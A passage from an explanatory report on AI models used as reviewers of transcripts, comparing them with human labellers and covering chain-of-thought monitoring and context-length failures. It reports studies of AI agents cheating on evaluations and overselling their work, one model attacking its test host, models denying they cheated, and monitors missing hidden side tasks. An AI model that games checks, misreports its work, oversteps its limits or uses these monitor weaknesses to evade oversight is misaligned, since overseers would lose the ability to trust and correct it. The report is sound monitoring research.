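| Tactics to prolong the chat | 95.0% (0.90) | 82.5% (0.66) | 77.5% (0.55) | 57.5% (0.18) |

Claude did as well as people at recognising when a chatbot claims to have a body or a childhood, which can be clear from a single sentence. Flattery was harder for all three models to recognise, because the reviewer has to judge whether the user's message deserved the praise. There were only 20 responses for each behaviour, so small differences mean little, but the gap on flattery is large and appears with every model.

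Claude also had an advantage over the other models because Huang and colleagues had revised the rubrics until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading of each rule. Another model may apply the same wording differently.

Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026), in *SciIntBench*, found closer agreement on a simpler question. They asked 16 AI models for help with research misconduct, such as inventing data, and two reviewer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether each response refused or helped. Three people labelled 997 of the responses. Agreement between any two of them, measured by kappa, was between 0.85 and 0.89, and the reviewer models' agreement with the majority human label was 0.86 and 0.87.

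Agreement depended on how the request was worded, but not simply on how well it hid the misconduct:

| Wording of the request | All three people agreed | GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 79.5% | 87.5% |
| Overt | 92.5% | 93.0% |
| Covert | 77.2% | 77.7% |
| Most covert | 94.0% | 96.5% |
| Benign | 98.0% | 99.0% |

A likely explanation is that the two kinds of request were for different things. In the published examples, the "covert" requests are for advice, such as how to write up an unfinished experiment without weakening the story. The "most covert" requests, which an AI model had rewritten, are for a finished piece of text. It is easier to tell whether a chatbot wrote the requested text than whether its advice amounts to help with misconduct, and people also found the advice harder to judge.

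The reviewer models also received different instructions for misconduct requests and benign ones, so, unlike a reviewer of ordinary conversations, they didn't have to work out which requests were improper. Their high agreement with people is therefore evidence that they can recognise a refusal, but not that they can detect hidden misconduct.

### A large gap on safety in customer calls

The voice-agent study by Singh and colleagues found much larger differences. Three trained people and two reviewer models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 (both from 2025), scored 242 conversations between customers and AI voice agents, about half for a telecom company and half for a shop. People and models gave similar scores for how efficiently the agent used its turns, but not for safety:

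| Average score | Person | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom: safety of irreversible actions | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Telecom: safety recall | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Retail: safety of irreversible actions | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Retail: safety recall | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The table gives one person's scores. In telecom, the other two people also scored far above the models. In retail, the gap was smaller, and in one case it depended on which person the models were compared with.

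Singh and colleagues conclude that people recorded far more safety events than the models did. They suggest that the models misjudged cases where an agent passed a risky request to a person, for example when a customer's SIM card was locked. Passing the request on is the safe thing to do, but the models sometimes treated it as a failure to finish the job. If so, part of the gap comes from safe behaviour that the models didn't record, and the study is weaker evidence that they overlook dangerous behaviour.

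There are other reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. One person's average safety recall in telecom was 1.043, which is impossible if recall means the share of real cases found. Another person's retail scores were identical in all three versions of the test. The study also compares only averages, so it cannot show how often a person and a model agreed about the same conversation. The researchers work for Sprinklr, a company that sells customer service software.

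### Why agreement does not show who is right

Suppose that every reviewer is equally accurate on all items and that their mistakes are independent. If people are right with probability a and the AI reviewer with probability j, then:

agreement between two people = a² + (1 − a)²

agreement between the AI and a person = aj + (1 − a)(1 − j)

In the first EUDAIMONIA test, people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time and with Claude 86.7%. Under these assumptions, the people would be right about 94% of the time and Claude about 92%.

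But the assumption that mistakes are independent is doubtful. Suppose people and Claude all misunderstand the rule in the same way, and that reading gives the wrong answer for a fifth of the responses. They would agree exactly as often as if their mistakes were independent, but people would be right only about 76% of the time and Claude about 75%. We can't tell from the agreement figures alone which case is true.

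A study of legal review shows how much measured recall can depend on the choice of standard. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot had two teams of professionals review the same 5,000 documents from a company merger. The teams had 77% and 84% recall, by Grossman and Cormack's calculation, when measured against a standard in which a senior lawyer settled their disagreements. The same reviews had 49% and 53% recall when measured against the documents that the company had originally handed over.

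Faulty labels can make a better AI reviewer look worse than a weaker one. If the label for the shredding email came from the reviewer who overlooked it, a model's flag on that email would count as a false positive.

### What happens when people see the AI's verdict first

An organisation can also combine AI and human review, usually by having a person check what the AI flags. This only helps if the person notices when the AI is wrong.

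Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made some of them wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Correct suggestions may have improved ratings compared with working alone, so the whole gap can't be attributed to harm from wrong ones. Still, reviewers who are so rarely right when the AI is wrong are a weak safeguard against its errors.

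*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, as reviewing does.

Adding the AI tended to help when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make results worse when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled it too often. An organisation should therefore measure how well each does alone before assuming that a human check will improve the result.

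An early OpenAI study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), was more encouraging about false flags. McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code written by AI. The model found more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported problems that weren't there. People working with it found about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The models in this study are now far out of date. The 2026 comparisons above used newer ones, but the people in them labelled the items independently, so they cannot show whether teams of people and AI have improved.

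The low-prevalence effect may also return when people check flags. In the earlier example of a million records, a reviewer with a false-positive rate of 1% produced 10,089 flags, of which 90 (0.9%) were real. That is close to the 1% prevalence at which Wolfe's participants missed 30% of targets. If the person checking the flags missed the same share, they would dismiss about 27 of the 90 real cases. Fewer false flags would save time and might also keep people attentive.

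Another option is to have people and AI read the same records independently, then to investigate anything that either flags. If a person catches 70% of cases and the AI 80%, and their misses are independent, together they catch 94%. This avoids over-reliance on the AI because nobody sees its verdict first. But people have to read every record, and both reviewers' false flags add up, so this is practical only for a small number of high-risk records.

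### Which parts of review suit AI, and which suit people

AI has an advantage in coverage. Even a careful person who reads a random 1% of the records will find only about 1% of the cases. An AI reviewer that reads everything with 50% recall will find half of them, provided that someone can deal with the flags. AI is also more consistent, as Im found when GPT-4.1-mini read the same conversations twice. But this consistency means that a model that misreads a rule will repeat the mistake throughout the collection, while a person's mistake affects only the records they read.

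People are more useful when the answer depends on context. The flattery results suggest they are better at some social judgements, and the telecom results suggest they are better at recognising when a problem should be handed over. Sometimes they do better only because they can get more information, such as whether one of Snowflake's engineers had permission to run what looked like an attack.

A person must still be accountable, even if AI does nearly all the reading. Under US federal rules, a lawyer who responds to a request for documents must certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that the response follows the rules and has no improper purpose. An incomplete response counts as a failure to respond. Grossman and Cormack argue that lawyers can meet these duties without having someone read every document, since people who do so miss many relevant ones. But the lawyer needs evidence about what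 the software missed, for example from reading a sample of the documents it left out.

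## What information and instructions does a reviewer need?

When people do better than an AI reviewer only because they know more, some of that knowledge can go into the reviewer's prompt. The model has little else to work from, so better instructions and background can improve its verdicts. But more information doesn't always help. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged far more good work after Im gave it the customer service policy.

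### What CAISI gives its reviewers

At the end of 2025, CAISI described the prompt for its system for finding cheating in agent tests. The prompt starts with a rubric that CAISI writes separately for each benchmark. The rubric lists the kinds of cheating known to be possible on that benchmark, such as finding a published solution online, with examples of what to flag and what not to flag. An "other" category covers cheating that nobody anticipated.

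The reviewer can also mark when cheating led directly to a solution, which separates successes from the much more common attempts. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, every model tried to guess the secret string that proves a puzzle is solved, but CAISI found that no guess succeeded.

The prompt also contains the transcript, including the agent's tool calls, their results and the system messages. A reviewer looking for rule-breaking may need the system messages because they can contain the rules.

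Finally, CAISI adds facts the transcript may not show, including how the automatic grader scored the attempt and how the agent was supposed to solve the task. For tasks based on real software bugs, the intended solution is the fix the software's developers adopted. For Cybench, it is a written walkthrough and working attack code.

CAISI averages three models' confidence scores and uses a threshold of 5, so one very confident model can outweigh two that give low scores. Scores of 9, 4 and 2, for example, would trigger a flag.

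### Starting with too many flags

CAISI developed its rubric by starting with "overzealous" reviewers and then reducing false positives, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. An early version might flag every internet search, or every successful solution that differed from the expected one. People read the flagged transcripts and revised the rubric to stop flagging the innocent ones.

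This order makes sense because people who check flags never see the cases the reviewer missed. But each new exclusion could hide some real cheating. If the developers keep the human labels from earlier rounds, they can test whether the revised reviewer still catches the known cases.

The developers found that several other changes made the reviewers more reliable:

- The reviewers had trouble telling from the transcript whether an agent had succeeded, so the developers added the result to the prompt.
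- On hacking puzzles, the reviewers often mistook the intended solution for cheating. Puzzle designers hide the secret string in many ways, so a legitimate route to it can look odd. Giving the reviewers the walkthroughs made them much more reliable.
- Concrete examples helped, both of what to flag and of what not to flag.
- When the three models disagreed about a transcript, the developers checked whether the rubric was unclear.

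Some false flags came from the rules given to the agents rather than from the reviewers' instructions. In a test of exploiting known software flaws, the old prompt limited agents to the information, files and machines provided, but CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the target software's source code, as human researchers often do. The new prompt allows this but prohibits looking up details of the flaw or ready-made attacks. After CAISI made such changes, its reviewers produced fewer false flags.

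CAISI gives no figures for any of these improvements, so it is unclear which mattered most. It also doesn't report the finished system's recall or false-positive rate. The advice is plausible, but it comes from developers' experience, not a controlled comparison.

### Common mistakes in writing the instructions

The same is true of much of the advice in the paper by Dubois and colleagues, from AISI, CAISI and several other organisations. They say that much of what is currently known about reviewing transcripts comes from informal experiments. But they tested their worked example, a reviewer that detects refusals by agents doing hacking exercises, against human labels.

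Researchers first looked for refusals by searching the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few but missed clear refusals that were worded differently. They then gave a model definitions of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and persistent refusal. On 400 labelled transcripts, the model had an F1 score of 0.998 for whether the agent refused, and it chose the right category 99% of the time. Refusals are usually explicit, so this result shows how well a model can do on an easy question with a clear rubric, but not how well it would detect hidden misuse.

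A common mistake is to ask for a score from 0 to 10 without defining the levels in between. Models may then give mostly extreme scores. If nearly every record gets 0 or 10, moving the threshold from 5 to 7 changes almost nothing, so it is little help in balancing missed cases against false alarms.

If an AI reviewer is asked for its verdict before its explanation, the explanation can't influence the verdict, because the model writes its answer in order. Dubois and colleagues recommend asking for the explanation first, although the order matters less for models that reason before they answer.

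They also recommend putting everything that defines a category in the rubric, and using the rest of the prompt only to explain how to apply it. If the prompt includes an instruction to ignore failed attempts but the human labellers' rubric doesn't, the model and the labellers will apply different definitions, and their disagreements will look like errors by the model.

Sometimes a reviewer model refuses to analyse a transcript, for example by replying that it cannot assess the content. A system that flags only transcripts that get a "yes" would clear this one, even though no model had reviewed it. It is safer to count refusals separately and send those transcripts to another model or a person.

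If a rubric is revised to fit a few examples too closely, the reviewer may do well on those examples and poorly on new records. A different model can also interpret the same wording differently, so Dubois and colleagues advise retesting the whole setup after switching models.

### How Transluce looked for misconduct in 8,600 coding sessions

Transluce, a research group that makes software for analysing transcripts, used a much more detailed rubric in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026. Claude Opus 5 reviewed about 8,600 sessions in which AI agents wrote software for real users. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own work.

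The study looked for two behaviours. "Overselling" means giving the user a misleadingly good impression of the work, such as claiming that tests passed when the agent never ran them. "Monitor evasion" means weakening or skipping a check on the agent's work without the user's permission.

The researchers began with an informal description of each behaviour. Claude Fable, another AI model, expanded each description into a rubric, which people checked and rewrote where needed. They tried the rubric on 100 random sessions, read cases that the AI reviewer had called severe, and compared the reviewer's answers with a small set of human labels.

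After several rounds, they added GPT-5.6 Sol as a sceptical second reviewer. For each severe case, it wrote the best argument it could that the behaviour was absent, then decided whether that argument justified overturning the original verdict. People read the disagreements and revised the rubric again.

The finished rubric turns a vague question about honesty into a series of checks. For overselling, the reviewer lists what the agent told the user about its work, then looks for evidence of each claim in the commands and their results. If the agent says all tests pass, the reviewer looks for a test run. The reviewer then excludes claims that the agent properly qualified. "I couldn't test the page in a browser" covers that gap, but "Let me know if you hit issues" doesn't excuse a claim that everything works.

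The rubric's examples include borderline cases as well as obvious ones. In a severe case, a broken tool returned 16 empty answers to an agent's questions, and the agent recorded decisions that the user had never made. In a borderline case, an agent said it had verified that a link appeared in a website's menu, although it couldn't log in to see the page. Under the rubric, this is overselling but not severe, because the agent had some basis for the claim and the user could easily check it.

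### What the rates depend on

The results differed greatly between the two sets of sessions:

| Behaviour | SWE-chat, all cases | SWE-chat, severe cases | Transluce's sessions, all cases | Transluce's sessions, severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Transluce sometimes presents the severe rates of 1.9% and 1.8% as results for all 8,600 sessions, but they apply only to SWE-chat. Across both sets, each rate is about 1.1%.

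The rate of misconduct found also depends heavily on how broadly the rubric defines it. The broader definition includes cases in which an agent skipped an automatic check out of habit and a person still had to approve the work. A case is severe only if the misconduct is blatant or has serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into use. The share of SWE-chat sessions with monitor evasion is nearly eight times as high under the broader definition as when only severe cases are included.

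One user accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases, almost half. Transluce suggests that this user's sessions may have contained more explicit rules about code review. Agents can only evade checks that exist, so a careful user's agents may appear to behave worse than a careless user's. *SWE-chat* (2026), the paper that introduced the collection, warns that its users are early adopters who chose to publish their sessions, so the results may not apply to other users.

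Transluce does not report its reviewer's recall, false-positive rate or agreement with human labels. Without these figures, nobody can correct the measured rates for the reviewer's mistakes. That correction could be large, as in the earlier invented example, where it cut the flagged share from 1.9% to 1.1%.

The researchers worked hard to avoid false positives in the severe cases, and the rubric allows a case to be called severe only if the transcript contains strong evidence. But GPT-5.6 Sol checked only cases that the first reviewer had called severe, so it could remove false flags but couldn't find missed cases.

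### What a transcript cannot show

Transluce found misleading omissions harder to catch than active misconduct. For example, an agent might say that its code is ready to use when it never ran a required review. No single message shows the problem, so the reviewer has to find the rule that required the review, then check the whole transcript to confirm that the review never happened. Larger models sometimes managed this, but with difficulty. Qwen's success with skipped checks in Mohammadi's very short records is therefore weak evidence that it would catch them in long sessions.

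In other cases, the evidence is not in the transcript. Agents often justified skipping a failed test by saying that it concerned an unrelated file or an old problem, but they seldom checked. Without the full code, the researchers usually couldn't tell whether the claim was true, and they couldn't always judge how much harm skipping the test might do.

The user's wishes can be unclear too. One agent repeatedly overrode a protection meant to stop unreviewed changes, and the user asked for more changes without mentioning the overrides. A reviewer can't tell from that silence whether the user hadn't noticed or was happy to skip the review.

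Transcripts also don't always show whether an agent failed on purpose. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, has published a collection of agent transcripts that includes deliberate underperformance. Its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) says that some of this behaviour probably can't be detected from transcripts. An agent pretending not to know an answer may write exactly what it would write if it really didn't know.

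Some misconduct is visible only when records are compared. For instance, an agent that quotes higher prices to one group of customers may leave transcripts that each look normal. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tests an extreme version of this problem, in which a single transcript contains no information about whether the agent misbehaved. Reviewers that read one transcript were right between 49.6% and 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing, whether the transcript had two turns or 64. A better model or a longer transcript would not help, because the reviewer needs a second record to compare with the first.

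### Is the agent's own account good evidence?

An agent's report to its user covers only a small part of what it did. In 5,851 SWE-chat sessions, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) counts 355,942 tool calls and 41,622 written responses, between eight and nine calls per response. Agents have to leave things out, so a missing action is not by itself a sign of dishonesty. But a reviewer that reads only the report sees only what the agent chose to mention.

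Asking the agent directly is not reliable either. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examines models attempting hacking exercises, each with rules about which systems the model could attack and how. AISI counted an action as cheating if it went outside the exercise or broke a rule, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

An AI reviewer read each model's reasoning and actions, then labelled individual actions and the attempt as a whole. AISI revised the reviewer several times to reduce false positives. To estimate how much it missed, AISI tested it on cheating that people had found by hand. The post doesn't include the miss rate. Such a test can underestimate that rate if the cases people find are also easier for the AI to spot.

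All five models cheated in some attempts, at rates ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI describes its results as lower bounds because the reviewer may have missed some cases, but they are lower bounds only if the reviewer missed more cases than it wrongly flagged.

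When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged what they had done but said the rules allowed it. AISI says some of these cases may have been genuine misunderstandings. A model that misunderstood a rule could break it and still honestly answer "no" when asked whether it cheated.

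An agent's admission can still be useful because it shows a person where to look, but a denial is much less informative. To find out whether the agent used the internet, the reviewer can check the tool calls instead of relying on the agent's answer. Similarly, under Transluce's rubric, the reviewer must ignore an agent's claim that a check didn't apply unless the user's instructions or existing project files support it.

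A case in AISI's study also shows the value of evidence from outside the transcript. One exercise was impossible to solve because of a setup mistake. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. The alert didn't depend on what the model wrote in the transcript or how a reviewer interpreted it.

### What the chain of thought adds

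A model's chain of thought may reveal things that the model leaves out of its report, such as a plan to look up the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes between faithfulness, which is whether this reasoning reflects how the model really reached its decision, and monitorability, which is whether a reviewer can use it to detect a dangerous action. Incomplete reasoning can still help a reviewer if it includes the incriminating part. But an action that requires little thought may leave no trace in the reasoning.

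In AISI's study, models often cheated without revealing it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 decides when to write out its reasoning, and it wrote none in 87% of the cases where it cheated, The Decoder reports. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. In other cases, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. Reasoning like this is strong evidence against the agent, but a reviewer who finds none has only weak evidence that the agent behaved properly.

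Even so, access to the reasoning can help a lot. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), agents had to do a main task while secretly doing another, such as installing a program or writing a particular phrase to a file. Reviewers knew about the main task but not the secret one. METR set each reviewer's threshold so that it flagged 5% of innocent runs.

When GPT-5 was the agent and completed the secret task, reviewers that saw only its messages and actions caught it 52% of the time on average. When they also saw its reasoning, they caught it 80% of the time. One reason may be that GPT-5 could do much of a short secret task in its reasoning and then write only a brief answer to a file.

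Seeing the agent's reasoning helped reviewers much less when the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, which may have left out the useful parts. Reviewers also often caught Claude without the reasoning, so there was less room for improvement. The study can't separate these explanations. It used only six main tasks and nine secret ones, and METR had not prompted the agents to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

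*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found a similar gap between what models write in their reasoning and what they write in their answers to the user. The study tested open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on questions with misleading hints. A reviewer that read only the final answers would miss 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged this.

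How much a reviewer can learn from actions alone also varies by model. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested small models that pass information through the same layers several times before writing each word. Reviewers did much worse with actions alone than with the chain of thought. On a legal task, the action-only score fell from 93% to 32% for the smaller model when the number of passes rose from four to eight, but stayed above 95% for the larger model. These models are far smaller than those in AISI's study, so the exact figures may not apply there, but the results are a reason to measure the benefit of the chain of thought separately for each agent.

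### How length affects detection

Adding the reasoning also makes the record longer, and reviewers can miss things in long records. Sessions with coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Martin and Roger's *Classifier Context Rot* reports that most tests of reviewers use transcripts of less than 100,000 tokens.

Researchers added 800,000 tokens of harmless coding work to the start of transcripts in which an agent maliciously disabled a firewall. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all models from early 2026, missed the harmful actions 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. How many they missed also depends on their original miss rates. A reviewer that missed 2% of the short cases would miss 60% if its miss rate rose 30-fold, while one that missed 20% would miss 40% if its rate doubled.

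Harmful actions were hardest to find in the middle of a long input. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the transcript and 100,000 after it, a reviewer without extended reasoning caught only 5% of cases. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did much better. The prompt required every reviewer to give its verdict on the first line, so a model without separate reasoning had to answer before working through the transcript. It might have done better if the prompt had asked for the explanation first, as Dubois and colleagues recommend.

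Length can also cause false flags. In *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), reviewers gave suspicion scores to agents handling simulated bank transfers. When the researchers lengthened the transcripts beyond 30,000 tokens, innocent transcripts received higher average scores than malicious ones, so moving the threshold for flagging can't fix the problem.

The two studies used different tasks and lengthened the record in different ways, so they don't establish a general limit at 30,000 or 800,000 tokens. *The Oversight Gap* also found large differences between models. When reviewers had the records and the rule they needed for a comparison, two of the seven models were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones. Their results on short sessions didn't predict this, so a reviewer meant for long records needs to be tested on long records.

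After each tool call in the reviewer's prompt, Martin and Roger inserted a reminder to look for malicious actions. This helped reviewers find obvious attacks, but not subtle ones with 300,000 harmless tokens on either side. Running the reviewer several times during a session also helped, because the harmful action was sometimes near the end of what it had just read. But each extra run costs money and gives the reviewer another chance to flag something harmless.

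### What is lost by splitting or summarising a record

Another option is to split a long record into pieces and review each one. Dubois and colleagues recommend this because models often struggle to find information in the middle of long texts. Splitting works best when one piece contains all the evidence, such as a command that sends private data to an outside server.

Splitting a transcript can also separate an action from what makes it wrong. If the user prohibits changes to a database in the first message and the agent makes one 300 messages later, the reviewer of the later piece won't see the rule. Including the task and its rules with every piece would solve this, but it wouldn't help when the misconduct consists of several harmless-looking steps spread over the session. Dubois and colleagues kept transcripts whole for their refusal reviewer, because an agent may refuse at first and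 comply later.

A reviewer who reads a session in pieces needs a different question to catch omissions, because no single piece can show that an agent never ran a required review. The reviewer can look in each piece for evidence that the review took place, and a simple program can flag the session if no piece contains any.

False flags also add up. Suppose a reviewer wrongly flags 1% of innocent pieces, and a session counts as flagged if any of its pieces does. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false flag on an innocent session with 40 pieces is:

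1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33%

To keep wrongly flagged sessions to about 1%, the reviewer could wrongly flag only about one piece in 4,000 (0.025%). The errors probably won't be fully independent, but a threshold chosen for short records is still likely to produce too many flags when a session has many pieces.

A summary is easier to read in one go, but its writer has to decide what matters before the final reviewer sees it. In Transluce's study, some agents saved code with an option that turned off automatic checks. A summary that said only that the agent had saved its changes would omit that evidence. Cutting long messages can also remove evidence, as Im found when the software removed the order status that a reviewer needed.

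Yang and colleagues propose reviewing in two stages with a ledger, so that the reviewer doesn't have to judge the whole transcript at once. If each entry in such a ledger or summary includes the original message number, the reviewer can check the exact command before flagging the session. This protects against a misleading entry, but not against an action left out of the ledger.

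## Does it matter which model reviews, and do several reviewers help?

Two models can read the same record under the same instructions and reach opposite verdicts. The more capable model usually catches more faults, but it costs more to run and may also flag more work that has nothing wrong with it. Adding a second or third reviewer helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because AI models tend to make the same mistakes.

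### What a more capable model buys

In the customer service test, GPT-5.6 Sol caught far more faults than the two older models, but it also flagged far more good work. Based on the bills Im reports, each verdict, which took two readings of the conversation, cost about 0.3 cents with GPT-4.1-mini, 1.3 cents with GPT-4.1 and 2.9 cents with GPT-5.6 Sol. Reviewing a million conversations would therefore cost about $2,700 with GPT-4.1-mini and $29,000 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

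Checking false flags can cost much more than that. Even without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 11 of the 55 conversations that the human labellers judged entirely correct. At that rate, it would flag 200,000 out of a million correct conversations. If a person spent ten minutes on each flag, checking them all would take about 33,000 hours.

Strong models can also be too lenient. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on 1,019 records of AI agents using websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labelled each record, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The models often accepted failed runs in which the agent claimed success, but they rejected successful runs far less often. They relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots.

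On 284 hard records, mostly ones the labellers had disagreed about, the best model was right less than 70% of the time and the average model 52% of the time. Sun and colleagues considered only a few models accurate enough to trust, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 (both from 2026), and thought these too expensive to run on millions of records.

### When a small model is enough

Sun and colleagues then trained two smaller reviewers on about 100,000 judged records, with part of the training aimed at false claims of success. On the hard records, these reviewers came closest to the accuracy of the reliable large models, at a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the cost. The training records were separate from the test, and the researchers report that the improvement carried over to other benchmarks. But they built both the test and the reviewers, and used the test results to design the training,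 so an independent test would be useful.

Some small models don't write any text at all. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested 14 "decision models", which answer a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question with a probability. One of the tests, JudgeBench, asks which of two answers is correct, so guessing would give 50%:

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
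| Kev-4B (decision model) | 66.6% | 88.0% |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 84.6% | 93.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | not tested |

On their own, the best decision models did about as well as GPT-5.6 without reasoning. Adding a reference answer, which GPT-5.6 wrote once for each question, closed most of the remaining gap. The small model then only had to compare answers instead of working out which was right. CAISI's reviewers get similar help from the intended solutions.

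In a related test with 16 answers to each question, judging one answer cost about 0.03 cents with Jev and a shared reference, 0.5 cents with GPT-5.6 using reasoning, and 0.8 cents with Claude Opus 5.5. The saving from using Jev would probably be smaller if every record needed its own reference. Even the best decision models scored 10 to 12 percentage points below GPT-5.6 on long inputs, so they look better suited to short chats than to long agent transcripts.

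Another way to save money is to send only the doubtful cases to a large model. On LLMBar, a test of judging whether answers follow instructions, sending Opus only 17% of the items matched its accuracy of 91.7% when it judged them all. The method worked less well on JudgeBench, where sending Opus 60% of the items gave 92.3% accuracy, against 94.4% for Opus alone.

This approach works only if the small model is less confident when it is wrong. In the support-desk test by Mohammadi, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same confidence, 0.90, in 89% of its answers, so its confidence score would be almost useless for picking out doubtful cases. A model can also be confident and wrong when the evidence is missing from the record, as it was for many of Snowflake's flags.

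### How much does extra reasoning help?

Many models can reason more or less before they answer, and users pay for the extra text. Whether more reasoning improves a review depends on the model and the question.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade 200 proofs at two levels of reasoning effort. The higher level used about four times as much reasoning and raised the cost from 3.5 to 14.3 cents per proof, but agreement with the correct grades was 84% at both levels. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, agreement rose from 72% at the lowest effort to 84% at the highest.

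*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that larger models gain less from reasoning because they already judge better without it. The decision-model study only partly fits this. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, improved from 65.6% to 84.0% on JudgeBench when it could reason, but GPT-5.6 also improved by almost nine percentage points. On LLMBar, GPT-5.6 gained less than two points. Reasoning probably helps most when the reviewer has to work something out, such as whether a calculation is right, and less when the answer is visible in the text.

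More reasoning also seems to help AI reviewers find omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested an AI judge of clinical notes written from medical consultations. With the same prompt, the judge's score on 151 pairs rose from 0.546 with no reasoning to 0.669 with high reasoning effort. The gain is large, but the judge still made many errors.

The extra time can matter too. Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning took a median of 117 seconds per judgement on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B. Two minutes is acceptable for reviewing last week's transcripts, but too long for approving each of an agent's actions before it takes effect.

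Most of these studies report overall accuracy or agreement, which doesn't show whether reasoning mainly prevents missed cases or false flags. An organisation looking for rare misuse needs to know which.

### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

The same model can also give different verdicts on the same record, because AI models usually generate text partly at random. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) reports that repeated judgements of the same code can disagree and that small edits to the prompt can change the outcome.

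Overall accuracy can stay the same even when individual verdicts change. Gemini's verdict differed between the two settings on ten of the 200 proofs, but the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. If each proof had been a record about a different employee, the choice of setting would have changed the verdict for ten people.

Irrelevant details of presentation can change a reviewer's verdict much more often than random variation does. When Subramanian swapped the order of the two answers, Kev-4B changed its verdict on 38.6% of JudgeBench questions, while the strongest decision models changed theirs on 8% to 13%. When he repeated 50 identical requests to five of the models, they gave the same verdict 96% to 100% of the time. Running a reviewer twice on identical input would therefore miss most of this instability.

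Agreement between different judges is a separate question. Im cites a 2026 study of AI judges of code quality, by Chou in *Software Quality Journal*, which measured it with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). In one common version:

ICC = variation between items / (variation between items + variation between judges + leftover variation)

An ICC of 1 means all the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items, and 0 means none of it does. Suppose one judge gives three programs scores of 2, 4 and 6, and another gives them 4, 6 and 8. The ICC is 0.67, because the second judge always scores two points higher. Another version of the ICC ignores such constant differences and would give 1. The judges rank the programs identically, but if the organisation flags scores below 5, the first judge flags two programs and the second flags one.

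Chou's judges had an intraclass correlation between 0.457 and 0.565, so only about half of the variation in their scores came from the code being scored. The attitude set by the prompt also had a large effect, and Chou concluded that the judges were not interchangeable. An organisation that switches models or asks for a stricter review may see more flags even if nobody's behaviour has changed.

### Do models favour their own work?

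A company may use the same model for its agents and its reviewer. If models are lenient towards their own output, that reviewer will miss more of the agents' faults.

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that AI judges favoured their own answers, according to *Who Judges Matters* (2026). Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that AI judges recognise and favour their own text. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hardly any in some weaker Claude models. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

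A judge may score its own answers higher because it favours them or because they are better. To separate the two explanations, researchers can compare its scores with other judges' scores for the same answers. Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average of 4.5 and other models' answers 3.5, while outside judges give them 4.2 and 3.5. Then 0.7 points of the judge's one-point gap reflect quality that the outside judges also found, and only the other 0.3 points look like favouritism.

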